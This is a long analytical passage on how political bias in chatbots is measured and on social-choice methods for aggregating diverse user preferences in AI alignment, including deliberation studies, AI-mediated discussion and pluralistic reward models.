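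Many people want both stricter gun control and gun rights, for example gun owners who support background checks. Suppose that 40 people in 100 mainly want stricter control, 40 mainly want gun rights, and 20 want both. An answer wins approval from 60 per cent of the first group, 70 per cent of the second and 90 per cent of the third. If the canonical question groups the 20 with the supporters of control, approval is 70 per cent on each side and the answer counts as neutral. If it groups them with the supporters of gun rights, approval is 60 per cent on one side and about 77 per cent on the other, so the answer looks biased even though nobody's opinion of it has changed.

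Equal approval also makes it very valuable to be counted as a side, because a side with a tenth of the population has as much influence as one with nine tenths. Stray and colleagues acknowledge that people may contest who should be included. They suggest identifying the sides from the data, with a clustering method that picks *k* representative positions and guarantees representation to any like-minded group that makes up at least 1/*k* of the population. This is better than picking sides by hand, but somebody still has to choose *k* and a measure of how alike two people's opinions are. Among the 100 users of the previous section, the guarantee could cover a like-minded group of twenty if *k* were 5, but not if it were 4.

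Some people reject the idea of sides. One participant who read a two-paragraph answer on school vouchers replied that there weren't two sides, because supporters of vouchers were simply wrong. On abortion, conservatives' approval was 26 per cent lower for the balanced answer than for one that took their side.

### How AI companies test for political bias

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (October 2025) describes a test of about 500 prompts on 100 topics, which the company took from the platforms of the major US parties and from cultural debates. Each topic has five prompts, ranging from a charged liberal question through a neutral one to a charged conservative one. GPT-5 scores the answers for five faults that OpenAI identified by studying its models' behavior: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering one side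 more than another, and refusing to engage without good reason. OpenAI calls these faults "axes of bias", but the test's only axis of political disagreement is the one from liberal to conservative.

In OpenAI's published example on family values, the liberal and conservative prompts differ in subject as well as slant. The liberal prompts are about reproductive rights, while the conservative ones are about why young women are discouraged from having children. OpenAI found that charged liberal prompts reduced its models' objectivity more than charged conservative ones did. If other topics are like this one, part of that difference could come from what the prompts are about.

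A month later, Anthropic took a different approach in *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), writing 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. The prompts in each pair request the same kind of help from opposing political perspectives, such as an argument for Democratic healthcare policy and one for Republican policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then judged whether the two answers were equally helpful.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Stray and colleagues |
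|---|---|---|---|
| Who set the sides | The company, as liberal and conservative | The company, mostly from current US politics | The researchers, one question per issue |
| What earns a good score | Few of the five faults | Equal help for opposite requests | High and equal approval |
| Who judges | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7,434 Americans |

Anthropic's test can detect whether a chatbot writes three careful paragraphs for one party and a few bullet points for the other, but not whether it neglects people who agree with neither. A chatbot could get a perfect score even if every answer left out the views of someone who objects to both parties' healthcare policies.

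The ranking of models also depends on which measure a company puts first. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest of six models for even-handedness, at 97 per cent, but wasn't among the four that most often acknowledged opposing views. Meta's Llama 4 scored lowest for even-handedness, at 66 per cent, but came fourth for acknowledging opposing views. Anthropic acknowledges that very different measures of bias are possible and might give quite different results. It says it chose a "happy medium" for the number of dimensions because fewer models pass a test that covers more of them. That is a sensible way to design a usable test, but it made the number of dimensions depend partly on what models could achieve.

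Using another company's model as the judge helps a little. GPT-5 agreed with Claude's verdicts on even-handedness 92 per cent of the time, while human raters in a similar exercise agreed only 85 per cent of the time. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* notes that GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one answer sounded helpful but didn't do what the user wanted. Even perfect agreement between two judges who apply the same instructions doesn't show that the instructions cover the right things.

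By October 2026, Anthropic was reporting even-handedness scores of 99 per cent for three newer Claude models, according to *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026) by The Stochastic Parrot, an automated news site. The site found neither the number of prompt pairs nor any mention of the judge on the Anthropic pages it checked. If the score is right, the test can show little further improvement, and any remaining bias is probably of a kind it doesn't measure.

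A single left-right figure can also hide bias that changes direction from issue to issue. Stray and colleagues found an average gap of only 0.01 between liberal and conservative approval of Grok's default answers. But liberals approved more than conservatives did of the answers on abortion and universal basic income, and less of those on deportation and taxing the wealthy, so the differences largely cancel out in the average. The researchers also found that opinions on labour unions and the death penalty have little to do with the main liberal-conservative axis, so a chatbot could be fair along that axis and still treat one side of those issues badly.

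Governments can set the axis too. In July 2025 the Trump administration ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that show "ideological neutrality". According to Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, the order defines ideological bias broadly, and its examples include unconscious bias, intersectionality and systemic racism. All three are associated with the American left. A company that wants federal contracts therefore has a reason to measure especially carefully how far its models are from the left end of the axis. Fortune (2025) describes accusations of bias as a business risk across the industry.

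### Whether an inferred axis has an author

The obvious defence of all these tests is that every summary needs some frame. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that true neutrality is neither feasible nor always desirable, but that neutrality comes in degrees and is worth approximating. That seems right. It would be unreasonable to condemn a test for using an axis when the alternative is no test. A left-right test will, for example, catch a chatbot that refuses to help one party's supporters.

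A second defence is that people can challenge an axis once a company publishes it. Anthropic released its prompts and its instructions to the judge, so anyone can add a third perspective and run the test again. OpenAI published examples and a simplified version of its instructions, which gives critics less to work with. But publishing the axis isn't enough if users' answers stay private. Suppose the company with three blocs announces that it measured how forthcoming users want the chatbot to be, and that the blocs chose 5, 10 and 15. Nobody could tell from those numbers that two of the blocs rank the winner last, though anyone could work it out from users' separate answers on opinion and background.

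The third defence is that nobody chooses the axis when it is inferred from data. The three blocs offer some support for this. If we run principal component analysis on their ideal points, the main axis is opinion minus background. A and B are both at −5 and C is at 10, so the median falls on A and B together, which matches the result of the head-to-head votes.

Suppose the questionnaire has two questions about background for every one about opinion. Background then accounts for more of the variation, so the order along the main axis is B, A, C and the median is A. If the ratio is reversed, the order is A, B, C and the median is B. Users' preferences are the same in both cases, so whoever wrote the questionnaire has broken the tie, and may not have realised there was one.

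Of the six choices described above, the company can leave the number of factors to inference if it tests the result on hidden ratings. Hidden ratings can also help it choose between encoders, and a survey can show whether people understand an axis the way its name suggests. The other three choices are harder to check. Hidden ratings come from the same people answering the same question about the same outputs, so a model can predict them very well even if the company left out the answer most users would have preferred.

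Inferring the axis does make deliberate manipulation harder, because the author of a long questionnaire may not know which axis will emerge, while a company that defines an axis by hand can work out who will win. This protection is weak if the company can refit the model with different prompts, raters or encoders and publish only the result it likes. It would be stronger if the company committed to its choices before collecting the data, then reported how the winner changes under other reasonable choices. For the three blocs, such a report would show a different winner on each of the three axes in the table, and users could reasonably ask why the company chose "how forthcoming the chatbot is".

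## Whether people can agree on an axis by discussing it

A company doesn't need to impose an axis if its users agree on one themselves. Some political theorists think discussion can produce this agreement, and that it is a more realistic goal than getting everyone to want the same thing. *Two Concepts of Agreement* (List, 2002) distinguishes substantive agreement, in which people have the same preferences, from agreement on the axis alone, which later writers call meta-agreement.

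Full substantive agreement would make voting unnecessary, but List points out that people can agree on all the effects of a new industrial development and still disagree about whether its economic benefits outweigh the environmental damage. If they at least agree that this trade-off is the question, and their preferences are single-peaked along it, Black's result makes the median voter's preferred option the winner. List also cites studies in which a consistent group ranking was likely even when only 75 per cent of people, or fewer, fitted the same order.

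### Three steps to a shared axis

List divides the process into three steps, which List and colleagues illustrate with a choice between coal, gas and wind power:

1. The participants come to see the issue in the same terms. They learn that some energy sources are cheap but dirty and others clean but expensive, and conclude that the question is how to trade cost against cleanliness.
2. They agree on where each option lies. Coal is at the cheap and dirty end, wind is at the clean and expensive end, and gas is in between.
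3. Each person picks a favourite point and likes the other options less the further they are from it on either side. Someone who cares mainly about the environment ranks wind first, gas second and coal last.

After the third step nobody ranks gas last, so the group's preferences are single-peaked. List thinks the first step is the hardest because it requires people to agree about what matters, while the second is often a question of fact and the third a question of rationality. List also accepts that some issues involve too many separate considerations for people to agree on one axis.

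If people can agree on an axis by discussing it, that is the best available answer to the objection that the axis is imposed on them. The participants know what it measures because they defined it together, and anyone who thought it left something out had a chance to say so.

Single-peaked preferences don't prove that people have agreed on an axis. List and colleagues describe another route to such preferences, in which people copy the rankings of politicians they identify with. If the politicians' rankings fit an axis, their followers' rankings will too, even if the followers have never thought about the axis. The group then has single-peaked preferences without meta-agreement. This could also happen among people who take their rankings from the same chatbot.

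### Evidence from Deliberative Polls

List and colleagues tested the idea on nine Deliberative Polls from Texas, Connecticut, Australia and Britain. In a Deliberative Poll, organisers interview a random sample of the public and send the participants balanced briefing materials. The participants then meet for a weekend, alternating between moderated small-group discussions and sessions where they question competing experts and policymakers. At the end they answer the original questions again. Across the nine polls, participants ranked three to five options on each of 13 issues.

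To see how close each group came to sharing an axis, the researchers calculated *S*, the largest share of its members whose rankings all fit one order of the options. With *k* options and no ties, each ranking fits 2<sup>*k*−1</sup> of the *k*! possible orders. The average order therefore fits 2<sup>*k*−1</sup>/*k*! of the group's rankings, and the best order fits at least as many. This makes the minimum *S* 2/3 with three options, 1/3 with four and 2/15 with five, so an *S* of 70 per cent would be impressive with five options but nearly meaningless with three.

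| Issue | Options | Minimum *S* | *S* before | *S* after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing property taxes, New Haven | 4 | 33% | 52% | 80% |
| Electricity policies, Texas (average of six polls) | 4 | 33% | 48% | 60% |
| Electricity goals, Texas (average of two polls) | 5 | 13% | 24% | 35% |
| Airport service, New Haven | 3 | 67% | 77% | 81% |
| Head of state, Australia | 3 | 67% | 83% | 78% |
| Future of the monarchy, Britain | 3 | 67% | 65% | 65% |

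(The British figures are below the minimum because some people ranked options as tied.)

Across all 13 issues, *S* rose by an average of 10 percentage points. List and colleagues expected discussion to have less effect on issues that the public had already talked about at length, and the results support this. *S* rose by 14 points on the seven issues with the least public attention and by 12 points on the three with moderate attention. It barely changed on the three prominent issues (the airport, the Australian head of state and the British monarchy). The pattern remained after a rough adjustment for the different minimums.

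For ten of the issues, List and colleagues also compared participants by how many factual questions they answered correctly at the end. *S* rose by 15 points among the better informed and by 5 points among the rest. The researchers take this as evidence that people were thinking the issues through and not just copying politicians. The evidence is suggestive, but better-informed people may also know more about where politicians stand, which would make them better at copying.

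A small experiment in New Haven is evidence that the discussions themselves mattered. Half the participants discussed the airport first, and half discussed tax sharing first. On tax sharing, most or all of each half's increase in *S* came during the part of the weekend when that half was discussing it, and reading the briefing materials at home can't explain that timing.

Agreement on first choices fell in nine of the 13 cases, so people were not simply converging on the same favourite. But growing agreement on the worst option could also raise *S*, and the researchers' measure of agreement, which covers only first choices, would not detect this. Suppose everybody ranks the same one of four options last and ranks the other three at random. An axis with the unpopular option at one end will then fit 67 per cent of the group, compared with 33 per cent if everybody ranked all four at random.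 *S* would rise even though people shared no view of what the issue is about.

The Texan results give some reason to suspect this. Five of the groups ranked essentially the same four policies: conservation, new fossil-fuel plants, renewable energy, and buying electricity from elsewhere. After discussion, the best-fitting order was

- fossil fuels, renewables, conservation, buying in two groups
- renewables, conservation, fossil fuels, buying in two groups
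- fossil fuels, conservation, renewables, buying in one group.

Buying electricity, which was few people's first choice, is at the end of all three orders, but the order of the other options differs between groups. Another order may have fitted some groups almost as well, so the groups may have disagreed less than this suggests. Still, the three orders are hard to read as the same trade-off between cost and cleanliness.

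In Australia, discussion changed the axis. Participants ranked a president elected by the people, a president appointed by parliament, and the Queen. The best-fitting order had the elected president in the middle before the weekend and the appointed president in the middle afterwards. First choices for the appointed president rose from 69 to 209, and this option replaced the elected president as the Condorcet winner. *S* rose from 79 to 88 per cent among the better informed but fell from 86 to 68 per cent among the rest, many of whom still fitted the old order. A company that adopted the new axis for the whole group would have misdescribed almost a third of the participants who had learned less.

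All 13 issues already had a Condorcet winner before the discussions, so there were no cycles at the top for discussion to remove. Such cycles are also rare in the election data. The practical gain from a higher *S* was that more people could see the winner as a compromise, provided they recognised the line it lay on.

### The assumptions behind meta-agreement

Ottonelli and Porello (2012), in *On the elusive notion of meta-agreement*, accept that discussion may make preferences more single-peaked. They doubt that meta-agreement is a good explanation of this effect or a good goal, because the three steps depend on several assumptions that its defenders leave unstated.

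For the first step to work:

- People must put their view of the issue into words and commit themselves to those words in public, since nobody can inspect anyone else's private way of thinking.
- They must agree on two values, not one. If everyone agreed only that energy should be clean, they would all rank wind first and coal last, which is substantive agreement.
- They must agree that the two values are opposed, so that a point in favour of one counts against the other.

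The second step adds more:

- People must mean the same thing by the words. If "clean" means low carbon emissions to some and an unspoilt landscape to others, they may put wind at different ends.
- Ranking the options by one value must give exactly the reverse of ranking them by the other. Suppose wind becomes cheaper than gas but coal remains cheapest. Someone who cares only about cost now ranks coal first, wind second and gas last, which doesn't fit the order the group agreed on.
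- They must agree on the facts, including what each policy would lead to. Many political arguments are about exactly this, between people who share a goal.

The third step assumes that the earlier steps happened in order and are binding. Calling someone irrational for having preferences that don't fit the axis makes sense only if that assumption holds. Ottonelli and Porello reply that we usually find out whether people meant the same thing only when they rank the options. A ranking that doesn't fit is therefore more likely to reveal a disagreement that already existed.

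Carol could agree that the three chatbot defaults run from least to most committal and still rank the two-sided survey last, because she thinks it makes weak arguments look strong. On List's account, either she is being irrational or she has some other axis in mind. Neither description gives the company a reason to ignore her ranking.

Ottonelli and Porello conclude that meta-agreement works against pluralism, although its defenders recommend it as a way of preserving disagreement. People disagree about how to describe political issues as well as what to do about them. "Gender equality" means different things to a libertarian, a conservative and different kinds of feminist, and meta-agreement would require them all to adopt one meaning. It also places views that are merely different at opposite ends of a line and treats any third view as a compromise between them.

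They add that substantive agreement can be easier to reach. For example, feminists and liberals with very different ideas of equality have supported gender quotas in the name of equality, without settling whose idea was right.

Part of this objection is weaker against the evidence from Deliberative Polls. *S* can be high even if some people's rankings don't fit the axis, and List already said that preferences can be single-peaked without meta-agreement. But if people's rankings line up without a shared understanding of the issue, a company accused of imposing an axis can't claim that its users chose the axis, though it can still use the median.

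### Simulated discussions

Rad and Roy (2021), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and Coherent Aggregation*, used computer simulations to question whether discussion reliably helps at all. Sahrani (2025), in *Modelling Meta-Agreement through Deliberation*, explains their model. The participants take turns to announce their rankings, and after each announcement everybody else may move towards the speaker. A listener whose ranking is *r*, on hearing the ranking *s*, adopts whichever ranking *r′* between the two minimises

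$$\sqrt{b\,d(r,r')^2 + (1-b)\,d(s,r')^2}$$

Here *d* is the distance between two rankings, for example the number of pairs of options they order differently. Rad and Roy tried three distance measures. The listener's bias towards their own opinion is *b*, which runs from 0 to 1.

Rad and Roy found that discussion among strongly biased participants tended to create inconsistent group preferences instead of removing them. A small example without ties shows how this can happen. Suppose Alice, who ranks the defaults *a*, *b*, *c*, meets two people who share Dan's ranking, *c*, *b*, *a*. The majority ranking is initially *c*, *b*, *a*, so there is no cycle. Everyone has a bias of 0.8, and Alice speaks first.

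Her ranking differs from each listener's on all three pairs, and under the formula each listener reverses exactly one. They can do this equally well by swapping their top two options, which gives *b*, *c*, *a*, or their bottom two, which gives *c*, *a*, *b*. If one listener does each, the group now has the rankings of Alice, Bob and Carol, and its majorities form a cycle. Further discussion doesn't help, because any two of these rankings differ on only two pairs, which at this level of bias isn't enough to make anyone change their ranking.

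Rad and Roy also let participants rank options as tied. They argue that a group's preferences then need to be single-plateaued, meaning that each person's ranking may have a flat top of several neighbouring favourites instead of a single peak. Their simulated discussions tended to bring preferences closer to this condition. But they argue that List's account of how meta-agreement leads to single-peaked preferences doesn't carry over to single-plateaued ones, so the improvement needs another explanation.

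Sahrani replies that the model leaves out meta-agreement, because its participants only announce rankings and never discuss what the issue is about. In Sahrani's own simulations, participants also exchanged views on where each candidate stood on several policies, and discussion could then reduce cycles and bring preferences closer to being single-peaked. The two sets of simulations are compatible, and they suggest that what people discuss matters and that hearing other people's conclusions without their reasons may do harm.

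Discussion also gives people new opportunities to lie about their preferences. Suppose one stubborn participant wants *a*, *b*, *c* and everybody else ranks *b*, *a*, *c* with a bias of 0.5. If the stubborn participant pretends to rank *a*, *c*, *b*, the others will move halfway and adopt *a*, *b*, *c*. Sahrani proves that adding a predictable discussion to a vote can't escape Gibbard and Satterthwaite's theorem when people may start with any ranking, because the discussion and the vote together amount to one voting rule. Choosing the median removes the incentive to lie only once preferences are single-peaked, so it offers no protection during the discussion that is supposed to make them so.

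### The Habermas Machine

It would be expensive to hold a weekend meeting for every contested question that a chatbot has to answer. AI mediators could make discussion much cheaper. The best known is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, named after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher who studied how people reach understanding through communication. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, describe how it works:

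1. Each member of a small group writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts a number of possible group statements, for example 32.
3. A reward model uses each member's opinion to predict how that member would rank the drafts.
4. A voting method combines the predicted rankings and selects the leading drafts, which the members then rank themselves.
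5. The members write critiques of the winning statement, and the machine uses them to draft and select revised versions.
6. The members rank the revised versions, then choose between the original winner and the revised one.

The process takes about 15 minutes per question. The reward model in the third step differs from an ordinary one because it predicts a separate ranking for each person, so the designers have to choose openly how to combine people's preferences. Tessler and colleagues report that this simulated election contributed more to people's endorsement of the statements than any other part of the system.

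The evaluations involved more than 5,700 participants. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026) reports that about 56 per cent preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators. Groups were less divided after the process. The first statements weighted majority and minority opinions in proportion to their numbers, while the revised ones gave minority opinions more than their proportional weight.

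Critics object that the system aims at agreement and then counts agreement as success. Noema's *Democracy Needs Friction To Function* argues that the designers decided before anyone took part that the goal of democracy was consensus. Zaghouani reports the philosopher Alessandro Volpe's point that Habermas himself didn't think deliberation should be organised around reaching consensus. Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, argues that the system gives humans a secondary role.

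The criticism is strongest against the finding that groups became less divided, since a narrower range of opinion isn't necessarily better. It is weaker against the approval ratings, because it is reasonable to measure whether group members endorse a statement meant to represent them, and they had a chance to criticise it first.

The more important limit for the question of axes is that the Habermas Machine looks for substantive agreement, in the form of a text people will accept, without requiring them to agree on what the issue is about. A statement in favour of "fairness" might win everyone's support because each person reads the word differently. Ottonelli and Porello might not mind, since people would keep their own views of the issue, but it wouldn't give a company a shared axis. The language model also writes all the drafts, which gives it some of the power over the options that Riker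 called heresthetic, though participants can push back through their critiques.

### AI representatives

Another approach is to give each person an AI representative that argues on their behalf. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*. Each representative interviewed the person it spoke for and then joined a discussion with other representatives, while a separate AI system drafted the policy.

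In their first experiment, the representatives of simulated people wrote policies on how to govern large groups of AI agents. They agreed so readily that the 1,000 discussions ended at the earliest possible round, and the simulated people were easily satisfied with the results. The researchers therefore had the representatives divide a fixed budget among four priorities instead, so that any gain for one was a loss for another. Outcomes then varied more, and the simulated people could be dissatisfied. This supports the worry about the Habermas Machine, because it suggests that people, or at least simulated ones, can endorse the same general text while wanting quite different things.

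The researchers next ran 5,947 budget discussions to find out what makes a representative influential. They measured influence by how closely the final budget matched the one the representative's simulated person wanted. If that person wanted to split the money into shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent and the group settled on four equal shares, 20 per cent of the budget would be in the wrong place, so the similarity would be 80.

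People had more influence if they told their representative to write longer messages or to be less cooperative. Stating the preferred numbers also helped, and stating them honestly helped more than exaggerating them. Representatives had more influence if they spoke later or ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, and less if they ran on Mistral Large. Telling a representative to be more analytical made no clear difference.

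Exaggeration did worse than honesty, which is reassuring, but the other results make it hard to treat the outcome as a fair summary of what people want. Two people with equally strong views could have different amounts of influence because one knew to ask for long, stubborn messages. Anthis and colleagues suggest limiting how often each representative may speak, but they haven't tested this.

Finally, 746 Americans tried three ways of setting a budget: joining a discussion with four AI agents themselves, sending a representative, or giving their views to a single AI system that wrote the policy alone. Average satisfaction was 7.6 out of 10 for taking part directly, 6.9 for sending a representative and 6.1 for the single system. People's preferred budgets also changed most when they took part directly, by 15.4 percentage points, against 13.9 with a representative. Eighty per cent of participants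 were moderately or extremely worried about manipulation, and one complained that their representative had been "steamrolled".

None of these studies of AI-led discussion reports whether preferences became more single-peaked. The data from the budget study wouldn't show it directly, because each person gave one preferred budget and didn't rank a common list of alternatives. Participants in the Habermas Machine experiments did rank statements before and after writing critiques, but the statements were different each time. Their groups were also very small. When five people rank four options at random, three or more of the rankings will often be single-peaked along some ordering of the options.

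Simulated people aren't yet a good substitute for real participants. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) built AI agents from the records of people who took part in a 2017 South Korean poll on whether to finish two nuclear reactors. The agents reproduced neither the participants' starting opinions nor how those opinions changed. Letting the agents debate didn't consistently bring them closer to the real results than having each one reason alone.

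A useful experiment would have a large random sample of people rank the same four or five options before and after an AI-led discussion, and then say in their own words what they thought the issue was about. It should also vary how the AI mediator introduces the issue. Anthis and colleagues cite evidence that AI agents assigned different political positions drift towards their model's own leanings during a debate, so a mediator might well draw people towards its own framing. If *S* rose in every group but each group ended up with the axis its mediator had suggested, the discussion would have spread an imposed axis rather than helped participants find their own.

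## Methods that keep more than one dimension

If users don't share an axis, and discussion doesn't produce one, a company can keep their views separate. PAL's typical users, MaxMin-RLHF's separate reward models and Nash learning's mixed answers all do this to some extent. Four newer methods try to preserve how many people hold each view, or how much each person gains or loses. All of them still assume some structure, and they need different data.

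### Several reward models with weights

If 70 per cent of users prefer answer A to answer B, a Bradley–Terry reward can predict this split, but a chatbot trained on that reward with a light drift penalty gives A nearly every time.

In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) propose training several reward models and giving each a weight. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of answers, the total weight of the reward models that favour an answer equals the share of people who prefer it. If 70% of people prefer answer A and 30% prefer answer B, two reward models are enough for this pair, one favouring A with a weight of 0.7 and one favouring B with a weight of 0.3.

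With more pairs, an exact match may be impractical, so the definition allows an average squared error of ε:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\hat p(x,y,y') - p(x,y,y')\big)^2\Big] \le \varepsilon$$

Here *p* is the share of people who prefer *y* to *y′* as an answer to prompt *x*, and *p̂* is the total weight of the reward models that agree with them. If 70 per cent of people prefer A, a single reward model that favours A counts as predicting 100 per cent, so its squared error is 0.3², or 0.09. Five equally weighted reward models, four favouring A and one favouring B, predict 80 per cent, which reduces the squared error to 0.01.

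The number of reward models needed for a given accuracy doesn't depend on the number of users. If we pick *k* users at random and give each a reward model that matches their preferences, the models work like an opinion poll of *k* people. When a share *p* of all users prefers one response to another, the poll's estimate of *p* has an average squared error of *p*(1 − *p*)/*k*, which is never more than 1/(4*k*). Some set of *k* models must do at least as well as the average, so 1/(4ε) models, rounded up, are always enough to keep the average squared error within ε. For a typical error of 10 percentage points (ε = 0.01), that means 25 models.

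The proof shows that such a set exists but not how to find it, since companies never observe anyone's full preferences. Halpern and colleagues prove that finding a perfectly calibrated set is NP-hard even for a single prompt with known splits, so no fast method works in every case unless P = NP. As a shortcut, they train one reward model, train the next on the remaining errors, adjust the weights and repeat.

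On four datasets, two to four reward models trained this way matched the splits on new prompts better than any single reward model could, and the gains tapered off at around six models. But the researchers treated the single reward model as certain about every pair, and an ordinary Bradley–Terry model, which predicts percentages, might match the splits just as well. The main advantage of having several reward models is that a company can train a separate chatbot on each, instead of giving everybody the responses that 70 per cent of people prefer.

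Some of the calibration can be lost at that stage. In their 2026 survey, Halpern and colleagues warn that a chatbot does not necessarily inherit the good properties of its reward model. If the drift penalty makes each of the two chatbots give its favoured answer only 90 per cent of the time, the weighted mixture gives A 66 per cent of the time instead of 70.

A set of reward models can also match how users split on every pair and still misrepresent what they like best. Suppose half the users rank the three defaults *a*, *b*, *c* and the other half rank them *c*, *b*, *a*. Every comparison splits evenly. Two equally weighted reward models that rank them *b*, *a*, *c* and *c*, *a*, *b* produce the same even splits, so the set is perfectly calibrated. Yet one model ranks *b* first, which no user does, and neither ranks *a* first. Pairwise comparisons can't reveal this mistake, so the company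 would have to ask people to rank longer lists or pick the best of several answers.

### Compressing many rankings into a few

Halpern, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Proportionality in Ranking Compression*, start from such rankings. In their problem, *n* users rank the same options, and the company must replace their rankings with *k* representative ones, perhaps to train *k* reward models. If at least *t* · *n*/*k* users share a certain pattern, at least *t* of the *k* rankings must have it too. The paper considers three kinds of pattern:

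- Positional proportionality protects an option's place among the top few.
- Pairwise proportionality protects a preference for one option over another.
- Proportionality for solid coalitions protects a set of options that people rank above all the others, in any order.

The number of representative rankings, *k*, determines which minorities are guaranteed a place. If seven out of ten users prefer A to B, three rankings guarantee the majority two places and the minority none, because each guaranteed place requires 3⅓ users. Four rankings guarantee the majority two places and the minority one.

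A set of rankings can also satisfy one of the three requirements and fail another. For example, Alice and a second user might rank three options *a*, *b*, *c*, while Bob ranks them *b*, *c*, *a* and Carol ranks them *c*, *a*, *b*. If these four rankings are compressed into two, the rankings *b*, *a*, *c* and *c*, *a*, *b* satisfy pairwise proportionality, but neither puts *a* first, although it is the favourite of half the group. Alice's and Bob's rankings satisfy all three requirements, and so do Alice's and Carol's, so somebody has to decide whether to leave out Carol's ranking or Bob's.

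Halpern and colleagues prove that a company can always achieve either positional proportionality or proportionality for solid coalitions, and they give a fast algorithm for each. Pairwise proportionality can be impossible whenever there are at least two representative rankings and at least two more users than representative rankings. Their example with four users and two representative rankings needs 24 options, and a computer search found no failure with seven or fewer. That suggests failures are rare in short lists, though a chatbot has far more than seven possible answers.

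If users' preferences are single-peaked, meaning that all their rankings fit one axis, a company can satisfy all three requirements at once with representative rankings that fit the same axis. Single-crossing preferences also guarantee pairwise proportionality, and the representative rankings can then be those of real users. An axis is therefore useful even to a company that wants to keep several views, because it ensures that a small set of rankings can represent them fairly.

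Relaxing the pairwise requirement doesn't help much, because a company could meet half of it without asking users anything, by using any ranking and its reverse in equal numbers. The method also assumes that everyone ranks the whole list, but people who rate chatbots often compare only a pair or two. The paper leaves partial rankings as an open problem.

### Probabilities that follow group size

The method of Kim and colleagues needs only the share of people who prefer each answer in each pair, and it produces one chatbot that varies its answers. It finds each answer's worst head-to-head result, *u*, and makes the answer's probability proportional to it:

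$$\pi(y) = \frac{u(y)}{\sum_{z} u(z)}, \qquad u(y) = \min_{z \neq y} P(y \succ z)$$

People who like an answer best prefer it in every comparison, so *u* is at least their share of the population. With a 70–30 split between two answers, the chatbot gives A 70 per cent of the time. In the example from an earlier section, three users rank the defaults *a*, *b*, *c* and two rank them *b*, *c*, *a*. The chatbot matches their shares of first choices, giving *a* 60 per cent of the time, *b* 40 per cent and *c* never.

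The match isn't always exact. When half the users rank the defaults *a*, *b*, *c* and half rank them *c*, *b*, *a*, each answer's worst result is 50 per cent, so the chatbot gives each a third of the time. Supporters of *a* get two thirds of their fair share, and *b* gets a third of the answers even though nobody ranks it first. Kim and colleagues prove that every group gets at least 1/Σ*u* of its fair share, where *u* is each answer's worst result. This comes to two thirds here. A company can calculate this guarantee from its own data. No method that uses only pairwise shares can guarantee more than 2/*M* of a fair share in every case, where *M* is the number of answers.

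They also limit what a group can gain by lying. A group with share *w* can't raise its favourite answer's probability above (1 + *w*)/2, or 65 per cent for a group with a 30 per cent share. If there are only two answers, the group gains nothing by lying.

Proportionality conflicts with majority rule, because a rule that always picks the Condorcet winner gives other groups nothing. Kim and colleagues' method has a setting that moves between the two, which they tested on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. At the proportional end, people preferred the method's recommendation to a random film 60 per cent of the time, and the worst-served group received 0.49 of its fair share. At the majority end, the figures were 78 per cent and zero.

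The improvement was smaller for a language model trained on more realistic data. The baseline was direct preference optimisation, a standard method that trains on comparisons without a separate reward model. Over that baseline, the worst-served group's fraction rose from 0.38 to 0.50 when groups differed in the style they liked, but only from 0.13 to 0.14 when they differed in the level of expertise they wanted. Part of the problem was measurement, since another language model had to judge which group each answer suited.

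The rule is designed to match users' first choices and doesn't use their other preferences, so among the five users *b* gets no credit for being nobody's last choice.

### Choosing by the effects on each person

The methods so far count preferences. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, instead calculate how much each person gains or loses from a chatbot's behavior. They assume that a person's value for an answer is a weighted sum of its features, and that the chatbot chooses between two answers to each question. They then summarise its behavior in an impact vector, *ψ*:

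$$\psi = \mathbb{E}_z\big[\alpha_z\,(q_z - \tfrac12)\big], \qquad U_i = \theta_i \cdot \psi$$

For question *z*, *α<sub>z</sub>* lists the differences between the two answers' features, and *q<sub>z</sub>* is the chance that the chatbot gives the first answer. Person *i* has weights *θ<sub>i</sub>*, and *U<sub>i</sub>* is their gain over choosing answers by coin toss.

Suppose the features are directness and warmth, and a chatbot's impact is (0.3, −0.1), so it tends to choose direct and slightly cold answers. A user with weights of 1 and 1 gains 0.2. A user with weights of −1 and 1 loses 0.4, and would have been better off if a coin flip had chosen the answers.

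The main theorem describes the set of possible impacts, which is a solid with flat faces. Each point in it corresponds to one way of setting the model's weights. Finding the impact with the highest total gain is a linear programming problem, which computers solve easily. Requiring that nobody lose more than 0.1 removes part of the solid. The best remaining point is the one a company would find by giving extra weight to people who would otherwise lose more than that. Raising the minimum allowed impact as far as possible gives a max-min rule.

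The same framework shows how much welfare can be lost by removing every incentive to lie. For each question, the company could pick a person at random and give the answer that person would choose. Nobody can gain by misreporting under this rule, called random dictatorship. A single model can reproduce the rule's average effects exactly or as closely as the company likes. In the worst case, the rule loses nearly all the achievable welfare, because a majority with faint preferences outweighs a minority with strong ones. The losses in four datasets were smaller, and they grew as majorities became narrower.

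| What people chose between | Average gap between majority and minority | Welfare lost |
|---|---|---|
| Patients to receive a kidney | 66 points | 15.7% |
| Chatbot answers | 60 points | 26.0% |
| Recipients of donated food | 52 points | 31.0% |
| Victims in the Moral Machine | 41 points | 41.8% |

For chatbot answers, the researchers estimated how much weight each of 2,387 people gave to 15 features. Random dictatorship, ordinary RLHF, and even the policy with the highest total gain left some people worse off than a coin toss would have. Limits on harm protected these people but reduced the average gain, and most of that reduction came from accommodating a small number of people.

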